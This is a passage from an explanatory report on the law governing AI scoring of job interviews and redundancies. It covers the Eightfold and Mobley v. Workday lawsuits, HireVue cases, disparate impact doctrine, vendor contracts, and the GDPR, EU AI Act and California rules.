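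The ruling concerns automated decisions. If a manager really made the choice, the employee can still get her data but may have no right to this kind of explanation of the software. An employer that says a manager decided should at least be able to give the manager's reasons. Like *SCHUFA*, the ruling does not bind British courts.

### Illinois and the case against Eightfold

American law is patchier. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies to recorded interviews. Before the interview, an employer that plans to use AI to analyse the recording must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get her consent. If she asks, the employer must delete the recording within 30 days and tell anyone else who has a copy to do the same.

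The Illinois Act gives an applicant notice and a general description, but no right to her score, the reasons for it or a fresh decision. Refusing consent stops the AI analysis, but the Act doesn't require the employer to interview her another way. It also doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalty is. It covers applicants for jobs based in Illinois, so it may cover employees reapplying for their own posts, but probably not staff who are only scored for redundancy. Asking for the recording to be deleted could weaken an applicant's challenge, because it is her best evidence.

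The notice that California's SB 947 will require after some dismissals does not have to explain the score.

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a company whose software ranks applicants for large employers. Their lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, argue in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that an applicant's score is a report covered by the Act. Congress passed the Act in 1970 to regulate companies that sell reports on people to lenders, insurers and employers.

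Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. According to the complaint, the score draws on the application, the employer's own data, and outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and employers typically look only at people with high scores. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She says nobody told her about the score or gave her a copy.

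If the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain one, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must send her a copy and a description of her rights, and she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The Act defines employment purposes to include promotion and "retention as an employee", so it could cover redundancies too. Statutory damages are $100 to $1,000 per violation. According to the National Law Review, applicants don't have to prove that the software was biased.

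Eightfold denies the claims. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information people have provided, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (MLex, 2026) summarises the motion. Eightfold has also said that its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. The dispute is therefore partly about which data Eightfold used. The applicants, who have not seen their own reports, allege on "information and belief" that it used things like their social media profiles and location data.

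The complaint relies on 2024 guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said that hiring scores could fall under the Act. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, which helps the company on this point. By late April 2026 the case had moved from a California state court to federal court and was still at an early stage, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the case as undecided on 1 October.

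Even if the applicants win, someone with a HireVue score may not benefit. Eightfold reportedly collects information from many places, whereas software that scores an interview transcript uses what the candidate has just said. Under the withdrawn guidance, a vendor might also be covered if it used other employers' data to generate its scores. That would help the candidate, but a court doesn't have to agree. The right to dispute a report also works best for facts, because an applicant can show that a job title is wrong much more easily than she can show that she deserved a 4 instead of a 2.5.

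### A bad explanation and a good one

Suppose an employer with nine make-up artists keeps five of them, and one of the four who lose their jobs asks why. This reply would be inadequate:

> We assessed your video interview with an AI tool that analyses thousands of data points. Your result was in the lowest tier. Independent experts have validated the tool, and a manager reviewed all results before we made our decision.

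Every sentence could be true, and it would still leave her with nothing to check. A better reply might read:

> Sales and your manager's ratings counted for 75% of your total score, and the interview counted for 25%. You scored 71 out of 100 on the first part and 31 on the interview, which gives a total of 61. The lowest total among the people we kept was 64. You would have needed more than 43 on the interview to overtake that person, with your other marks unchanged. Software scored the transcript of your answers and did not use your voice or face. You scored 40 for customer service, 35 for teamwork and 18 for problem solving, and the interview score is the average of these. The problem-solving score came from your answer about a customer complaint. The manager who made the decision read the transcript but did not watch the recording. We attach the transcript, the recording and the marking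 scheme. You can appeal by 20 June to a manager who took no part in the decision and can change it.

She can check the arithmetic herself. Three quarters of 71 is 53.25 and a quarter of 31 is 7.75, which add up to 61. She was three points behind, and because the interview counts for a quarter of the total, she needed 12 more points on it to draw level.

| What the reply tells her | What she can now contest |
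|---|---|
| The weights and her marks | Whether the employer added up correctly and used the weights it had announced |
| Her sales and ratings | Whether the sales figures are right, or cover months when she was on leave |
| The transcript | Whether it matches the recording |
| Problem solving as a criterion | Whether the remaining posts need it, and whether one question can measure it |
| What the manager looked at | Whether anyone could have noticed a transcription error |
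| The 43-point threshold | Whether correcting an error would have saved her job |

Suppose she plays the recording and finds that the software dropped half of her answer about the complaint. She can ask the employer to have the corrected transcript scored. If her other two competency scores stay the same, she needs more than 54 for problem solving to bring her average above 43. At 57, her interview score would be 44 and her total 64.25, just enough to keep her job. At 30, the mistake didn't change the outcome, and she would do better to contest something else.

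The threshold is simple only because her interview score does not depend on how her colleagues did. If the score were a percentile, the employer would have to recalculate scores for the whole pool. A threshold also shows only how close she came, not whether the score was fair.

The employer has to base its reasons on the calculation that produced the score, not on a language model's summary of the candidate's answers. If a vendor can't say which words affected the score, it can rescore the interview with each answer left out in turn and report how the score changes.

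### Trade secrets and coached answers

Vendors object that explanations would let competitors copy their products and let candidates learn what to say. The second problem is more serious for employers. In the two-word model described earlier, the word "resolved" added 0.8 points to a rating. Once candidates knew this, they would all say it, and employers could no longer use the word to distinguish between them. People who could afford coaching would gain most, at least until everyone knew about the word.

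But the good explanation above contains no word weights, and it reaches the employee after the interview, when she can no longer change her answers. A large employer that asks thousands of applicants the same questions has some reason to worry that she could pass the explanation on, but it can change the questions. A shop choosing among nine people has less reason to worry, because it will probably never run the same interview again.

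Telling people beforehand which competencies the interview measures also carries little risk. Many employers already do this for interviews with human markers, because it helps candidates choose relevant examples. If a candidate can raise her score by adding a few words that don't improve her answer, the software has a weakness, and coaching firms have a strong incentive to find it whether or not the vendor publishes anything.

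The concern about competitors is a fair reason to withhold source code, but most employees would gain little from seeing it. The expert in Houston failed to reproduce the scores even with access to some of the code, and the Court of Justice thought that disclosing an algorithm alone was not enough of an explanation. An employee gets more from her transcript, her marks, the marking scheme and a second run on corrected data. Where a dispute does depend on the code, an independent expert can examine it under a duty of confidentiality, provided the vendor also supplies the data and a working copy of the system.

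The Texas court left what remains secret alone but told the employer that it could not dismiss people based on it, while the Court of Justice lets a judge or regulator examine it and decide how much to pass on. The European approach suits a single disputed score, but it takes time, and someone who has lost her wages may not be able to wait. The Texas approach puts pressure on the employer before it buys the software, because it can't safely use a score to dismiss anyone if the vendor won't support an appeal.

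## Deciding who is answerable

An employee who finds a serious mistake in her score still needs someone to hold responsible. The employer can say it relied on an expert product, and the vendor can say it only supplied a score and the employer made the decision. Her contract is with the employer, not the vendor, whose name she may know only from the interview link.

The worker's safest claim is nearly always against the employer, which stays liable under British and American law no matter who built the software. It is less clear whether she can also sue the vendor. The main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in California in 2023. The judge has ruled that a vendor can be liable, but nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated.

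### Why the employer stays liable

In Britain, people can bring an unfair dismissal claim only against their employer. Buying a reputable product helps the employer a little, because the tribunal looks at whether the employer acted reasonably. A company that read the validation evidence and checked that it applied to the remaining jobs has behaved better than one that trusted a sales presentation, but it still has to defend the dismissal as its own decision.

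Good faith counts for less in a discrimination claim. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer can discriminate indirectly by giving everyone the same test if the test puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify using it. In the leading case, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Home Office staff had to pass a general skills assessment before they could be promoted. For reasons nobody could explain, ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37% of the rate of younger ones.

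The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the gap existed and that they had suffered from it by failing the test, but not why it existed. The employer could still justify the test, or show that a particular person failed for some other reason, such as turning up late. The ruling helps anyone challenging a score that even the vendor can't fully explain, but they still need enough people to show a gap, and a single redundancy pool is usually too small.

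British law also makes an agent liable for discrimination it commits on an employer's behalf, and forbids knowingly helping an employer to discriminate. An employee could try either claim against a vendor. But a company that sells software subscriptions is not obviously an agent, and the second claim fails if the vendor didn't know about the bias.

In the United States too, an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to another company, as the Supreme Court said in 1978. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, that its recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the EEOC, one applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing.

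*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who advises employers to check vendors' products even when the vendors advertise them as free of bias. Connecticut has gone further, barring employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Blaming the software was already a weak defence, so the rule's main effect may be to stop employers from trying it.

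### Derek Mobley's claim against Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to receive and process job applications. The disputed features compare applications with job adverts and do not score video interviews, but the question of who is liable is the same.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and it dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). On 21 February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him.

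Suing Workday was risky because American discrimination law mainly covers employers and employment agencies. But a single rejection by one employer would have proved very little, and the applications had Workday in common.

In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's complaint because it did not explain how Workday fitted any of the categories the law covers, but the court let him try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the EEOC filed a brief that April supporting Mobley and arguing that Workday could be liable.

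### The vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted part of the amended claim on 12 July 2024. Her ruling starts from the federal statutes on race, age and disability, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring or firing. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. If so, Workday itself could be liable.

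At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that, without telling its customers, deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were exempt too, nobody would be liable. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the law to close this gap.

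She also explained which vendors would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet has done nothing wrong, because its product took no part in choosing. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

An interview-scoring vendor is closer to Workday than to the spreadsheet company. The employer chooses the questions and the cut score, but the vendor's model determines which answers score highly. The argument for holding the vendor answerable is strongest if the employer dismisses everyone in the lowest band, and weaker if a manager weighs the score against years of appraisals, because the employer has then kept most of the decision.

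Lin rejected other parts of the claim, ruling that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers, and that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it intended to discriminate. She allowed the claim to proceed under disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results.

### How much 100 rejections prove

Lin was deciding a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin therefore had to assume that Mobley's account was accurate and decide only whether it supported a plausible claim.

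He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, so a person probably had not read his application. This is some of his best evidence, but a simple yes-or-no filter set by Unum could also have rejected him at that hour. Workday would then be in the same position as the spreadsheet company.

The number of rejections is harder to interpret. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024, and more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

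(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ = 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But many jobs are much harder to get. If the chance of an offer were 2%, the probability would be 13%. Millions of people apply through Workday, and those with the longest runs of rejections are the most likely to sue. So Mobley's record justified an investigation, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

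Workday objected that nobody fit this description, because it did not make recommendations. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which labels an applicant's fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" and shows the label to the employer. Someone marked "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter then made the decision. The same would seem to apply to someone placed in a low band after a video interview.

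Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The 1.1 billion figure counts all rejections, including those where the employer had never turned on an AI feature, so it is not the number of people rejected by AI.

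The order's only immediate effect was to let people receive notice of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have done so.

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeal courts had earlier held that only employees can bring such claims. Workday wanted to appeal at once, but Lin refused permission in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The dispute matters less for staff facing redundancy, because the Supreme Court has recognised such claims by employees since 2005.

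Mobley and other plaintiffs had meanwhile added claims under California law, which Lin allowed on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can face these claims from applicants who live outside California because it allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The plaintiffs also do not have to show first that one of Workday's customers is liable. Many software vendors have their headquarters in California, so the ruling on out-of-state applicants could affect them too, though HireVue is based in Utah.

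### Workday's defence

Workday says its software considers qualifications, not protected traits, and its customers decide whom to reject. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

Workday's best argument is that many of the people suing may never have been scored, because employers can switch the features on or off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and both groups rejected the applicants or did not reply. It is hard to blame the software for the rejections if applicants did just as badly without it.

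But people joined the case against Workday because employers had rejected them, so their rejections would look much the same with or without a biased tool. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants, including those who succeeded, at employers with the feature on and off. If older applicants fell further behind when it was on, that would be evidence against Workday.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data for such a test. Workday says that the data they obtained contains no ages and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation dates could stand in for ages, as Lin suggested in 2025, but the employers hold much of the information. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday did not control it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On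 AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Employers and vendors can therefore send an applicant back and forth even after her case has reached court.

The same decision let Workday keep its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Companies need to be able to consult lawyers frankly. But Workday tells the public that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, and outsiders can't check that claim without the results.

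| Date | What the court decided | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate hiring functions to it | That Workday's customers did so |
| May 2025 | Older applicants could join the age claim together | That the software scored all of them, or harmed them |
| March 2026 | Applicants can bring age claims based on unequal results | That the software caused unequal results |
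| June 2026 | California law can cover what Workday does at its headquarters | That it discriminated there |

Lin will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people can afford to hire a software expert over one rejected application.

### A lie detector and a face scan

Two other lawsuits challenged HireVue interviews without trying to prove discrimination, so the plaintiffs did not need to compare pass rates. They argued that the law banned the method or required consent that nobody had requested.

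Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts in 2023 over a job application he had made two years earlier. State law forbids employers to require a lie detector test, and job applications must include a notice of this. Besides polygraphs, the law covers other devices and written tests if an examiner uses the results to detect deception or give an opinion on someone's honesty.

Baker alleged that CVS had used HireVue's software to analyse his face and voice, and had asked questions such as what integrity meant to him. He said the result included a judgement of his honesty. CVS could reply that human interviewers often ask about integrity, and that scoring someone's answer is different from detecting a lie. Baker's claim was stronger if the software used his expressions or tone of voice to judge whether he was honest.

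CVS argued that Baker could not sue over the missing notice, but in February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The two sides settled later that year. No court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test.

The theory may still apply to software that doesn't analyze faces, because the Massachusetts definition includes written tests. Software that scores a transcript for "integrity" might fall within that definition, though software that scores it for problem solving probably would not. The law also covers existing employees, so it could apply to a redundancy.

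In the Illinois case, *Deyerler v. HireVue*, the plaintiff sued only the vendor, in January 2022, under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks* (Willner and Murphy, 2022) explains that a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, say why and for how long, and get a written release. The plaintiff alleged that HireVue had done none of this properly. She also accused it of profiting from the scans and of having no public policy for destroying them.

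The Act applies to whoever collects the data, so it doesn't matter that the applicant has no contract with the vendor. Damages are $1,000 for a violation, or $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. For 5,000 applicants at $1,000 each, damages would be $5 million, even if all of them had got the job. That is a strong incentive to ask for consent, but the amount has little to do with how much harm a score caused.

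In February 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to continue, but there is no reported judgment on whether HireVue broke the Act. The claim about face scans would fail for interviews scored only from a transcript, so dropping facial analysis reduced HireVue's legal risk as well as the bad publicity.

### The dispute over unequal results

Most claims about biased scores still depend on disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, in a case about Duke Power, a company that required a high school diploma and passes in general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements much less often than white workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race and sex discrimination at work.

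A claim goes through these steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less of a gap, and that the employer refused to adopt.

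When an employer uses an interview score to decide redundancies, the third step may be the weakest part of its defence. The employer already has appraisals and sales figures for the people in the pool. If those predict future work at least as well as the score and produce a smaller gap between groups, the employer will struggle to explain why it needed the video. Age claims are easier to defend, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

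On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race.

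There is some evidence for this concern. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated against those who had passed, most of whom were white. An employer watching its impact ratio could be tempted to throw out interview scores for a similar reason.

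According to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion treats unequal results mainly as a way to uncover hidden intent. This approach is poorly suited to software, which can produce unequal results that nobody intended. Suppose a speech recognition system mishears a regional accent common among one ethnic group, and their interview scores fall, probably without anyone intending it. Under the traditional doctrine, the employer would have to justify using the score or stop using it. If liability requires a strong sign of intent, the employer could keep using the score, at least until someone told them about the problem.

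The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* lists the limits the opinion would impose: a low standard for business necessity, firm proof of causation, and a real burden on the worker to identify an equally effective alternative. A correlation of 0.24 with job performance might meet that low standard. The causation requirement would be harder on workers, because they seldom have the data.

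For now, the opinion changes less than its conclusion suggests. It binds the EEOC but not the courts, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and workers can still bring their own claims. The EEOC had already stopped bringing disparate-impact cases after a presidential order in 2025. The opinion concerns Title VII, while the collective of more than 15,000 people suing Workday relies on the separate age discrimination law.

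Fourteen state attorneys general published a reply on 17 September. States have their own discrimination laws, and a federal legal opinion does not repeal them. An employer that stops worrying about unequal results because of the opinion could still face a claim under California law, for example.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decision whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be a mistake, because a test can find a fault that the vendor can fix, such as poor transcription, without anyone changing a score based on race. A worker can also still sue over a gap that the employer chose not to measure.

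### What a contract can move

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A vendor might promise to pay the employer if use of its software violates discrimination law, or the employer might promise to pay the vendor if the employer misuses the software. Neither promise affects the worker's claim. She recovers from the employer, which then tries to get the money back under any indemnity the vendor gave.

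Software contracts also commonly cap what the vendor must pay. Suppose a dispute costs an employer £150,000 in compensation and legal fees, and the cap is one year's subscription of £20,000. Even if the vendor admits its software was at fault, the employer still pays £130,000. The employer may recover nothing if the vendor sold the product for recruitment only and the employer used it for redundancies.

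Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They can't control how thousands of customers set cut scores or treat their staff, and a modest subscription would not cover insurance for every dismissal. But a vendor does control its model and transcription, so an employer should be reluctant to accept the same low cap for faults in those.

In the United States, even a generous indemnity from the software vendor may not protect an employer. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a developer whose flats were inaccessible to disabled people could not recover its losses from the architect, because that would let the developer escape its own duties under disability and housing law. A court could apply the same reasoning to an employer and its vendor, so an indemnity is a poor substitute for checking the product before using it.

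Audit rights are more useful, because an employer with the records can correct a mistake before dismissing anyone. The contract should guarantee access to the vendor's records described earlier and oblige the vendor to help with an appeal. The Houston school district had no practical way to check its teachers' scores, so it couldn't defend the scores properly. The employer also has to share data with the vendor. Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. This protects applicants' privacy, but a vendor with such a contract may be unable to test for unequal results unless the employer agrees.

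An employer should also ask the vendor for bias tests meant to be shared with customers. The vendor has a good reason to withhold tests its lawyers commissioned, because it may lose the right to keep them secret in court if it shares them.

### What settlements leave behind

A settlement binds only the people who sign it. Because the MAC make-up artists settled, the next employee who loses her job this way has to argue the case from the beginning. Baker's settlement with CVS also left the lie detector question open.

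Employers have most reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, so the cases that reach judgment may make scoring software look safer than it is. But employers also settle some weak claims, and because the agreements are confidential, nobody can tell what share of the settled claims were strong.

Settling is often sensible for the worker. She gets money without waiting years and avoids the risk of a bad ruling that other employers would cite against later claimants. It would be unfair to expect someone who has just lost her wages to pay for a test case that would benefit everyone else.

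Rulings made before a settlement survive it. Later claimants can cite the Houston decision on secret scores and the decision to let Baker's case go ahead, although neither binds other courts. A settlement with a public agency can also have public terms and require reforms, as iTutorGroup's did; the company had to adopt new anti-discrimination policies and training. If Workday settles with a certified class, the judge will have to approve the terms and other applicants will be able to read them, but they would still not learn from the agreement whether the software discriminated.

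## Checking what the law required before the tool was used

Some laws set conditions before the software scores anyone. They ban certain methods, make vendors and employers manage the risks, or require them to test a tool and tell people about it. Most are newer than the MAC redundancies of 2020, and some of the most important did not yet apply in December 2026.

### The duty MAC already had

The GDPR, which still applied in Britain in 2020, requires an organisation to do a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. One example it gives is an extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. Scoring staff to help choose who keeps a job fits that description well.

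The employer has to describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and how it will reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator, the ICO, before going ahead. Necessity is hard to show in a redundancy, because the employer already has appraisals and sales figures. The employer is in a much stronger position if it wrote down a good justification before the interviews than if it first thinks of one at the appeal.

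Employers don't have to publish these assessments, and there is no public record of whether MAC did one. Anyone investigating a case should ask the employer for the assessment and check its date. An assessment that the employer wrote for recruitment would not justify using the same software on existing staff.

The ICO has also examined vendors. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that make recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity, often from a name. The ICO thought such guesses too inaccurate for checking bias, and found that vendors often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. (HireVue made similar guesses, but about American applicants.)

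The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The companies had agreed to the audits, so the ICO fined nobody. The audits did not cover tools that read emotions in video interviews, so they provide little evidence about the kind of software MAC may have used.

### EPIC's complaint about HireVue

American law imposed no general duty of this kind in 2019, so the privacy group EPIC used a consumer protection law. On 6 November it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue under the statute that bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

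The deception claim was that HireVue analysed candidates' faces while denying that it used facial recognition. This was the weaker claim, because "facial recognition" does not normally mean analysing expressions.

A practice is unfair under the statute if it is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Applicants could hardly avoid HireVue's software, since refusing the interview meant giving up the job. The injury was harder to prove, because it required showing that bad scores had deprived suitable people of their chance, and applicants didn't get to see their scores. HireVue could also point to faster hiring as a benefit.

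The FTC announced no action against HireVue and did not rule on whether the software was unfair. The complaint did add to the publicity before HireVue stopped using facial analysis.

A similar argument did succeed later, when the FTC had evidence of mistakes. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security in its shops for five years, after the agency accused it of letting the system wrongly flag customers as shoplifters. Those customers knew something had gone wrong because staff followed them or told them to leave, but an applicant with a bad score gets a polite rejection and may not learn of a mistake.

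### Bans on reading emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines say the ban protects job applicants as well as staff. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Under the guidelines, analysing the emotion in a written text does not count. A score based only on the transcript therefore falls outside the ban, even if the software infers from someone's words that she is resentful. The ban would apply if the software inferred this from her tone of voice.

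Detecting a smile does not count as inferring an emotion, so the ban might also not cover facial analysis like that in HireVue's early model, which did not need to name emotions. A vendor would find that much harder to argue for software that scored "enthusiasm".

California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, as Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* explains. The law also bans collecting "neural data", which comes from measuring activity in the nervous system. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed the state's limits on systems that try to determine employees' emotional states. Unless the text sets another date, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

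California's definition of a surveillance tool includes applications that collect employee data, so it could cover a transcript if the software used the words to predict how the employee felt. It would still not cover a score for problem solving. A score for emotional stability is less clear, because an employer could argue that emotional stability is a lasting trait and that the law is about passing states.

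The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the practices covered by an earlier draft "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". That draft also covered inferences from the way people walk. The research on facial expressions supports the description "scientifically questionable", at least for inferences about emotions.

Since 1 October 2020, employers in Maryland have needed an applicant's signed waiver before using a facial recognition service to create a facial template during a job interview. A template is a pattern of facial features that a computer can read. The waiver must be in plain language and state the applicant's name, the date of the interview, that she consents, and whether she has read the waiver.

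A transcript score needs no template, so Maryland's rule does not apply to it. It may not even apply to all facial analysis, because the statute describes technology that recognises people or persistently tracks them in images. Software that follows the corners of a mouth from frame to frame might count as tracking a person, or might not. The statute also sets no penalty, and an applicant who refuses to sign has no right to another kind of interview. (Illinois's video-interview law is broader, since it covers AI analysis of the words as well.)

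Most vendors can comply with all of these rules by scoring only the transcript for work-related competencies.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has a second set of rules that does cover text-only scores. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating job candidates and making decisions about promotion or termination. A vendor can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as an interview score does.

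The vendor must:

- identify and reduce the risks of the system throughout its life;
- check the training data for errors and likely biases;
- document how the system works and how accurate it is;
- design it so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it;
- assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database.

Vendors of employment systems do this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. A careless vendor could do it badly and not find out until a regulator asked to see it.

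The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the right training and authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell the affected employees and their representatives before using the system at work. Someone badly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

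The duty to follow instructions would matter a lot in a redundancy. If a vendor states that its software is for sorting applicants, an employer that uses it to choose staff for dismissal has gone outside those instructions, even if the software does its stated job well. The vendor could extend the stated purpose, but it would need evidence that the score works for existing staff, which few vendors seem to have.

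None of this applies yet. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields this date covers.

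The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. HireVue updates its models about once a year, so its exemption may depend on whether regulators treat a retrained model as a significant change.

Trade unions have criticised another amendment. Employers and vendors previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to support improvement in that understanding, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. That weakens a useful protection, since a manager who does not know what a tier means cannot review one properly. The amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help, because a vendor that can lawfully ask people about their ethnicity has less reason to guess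 it from their faces.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the European one. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their high-risk systems. The state postponed the law, then repealed it before it took effect.

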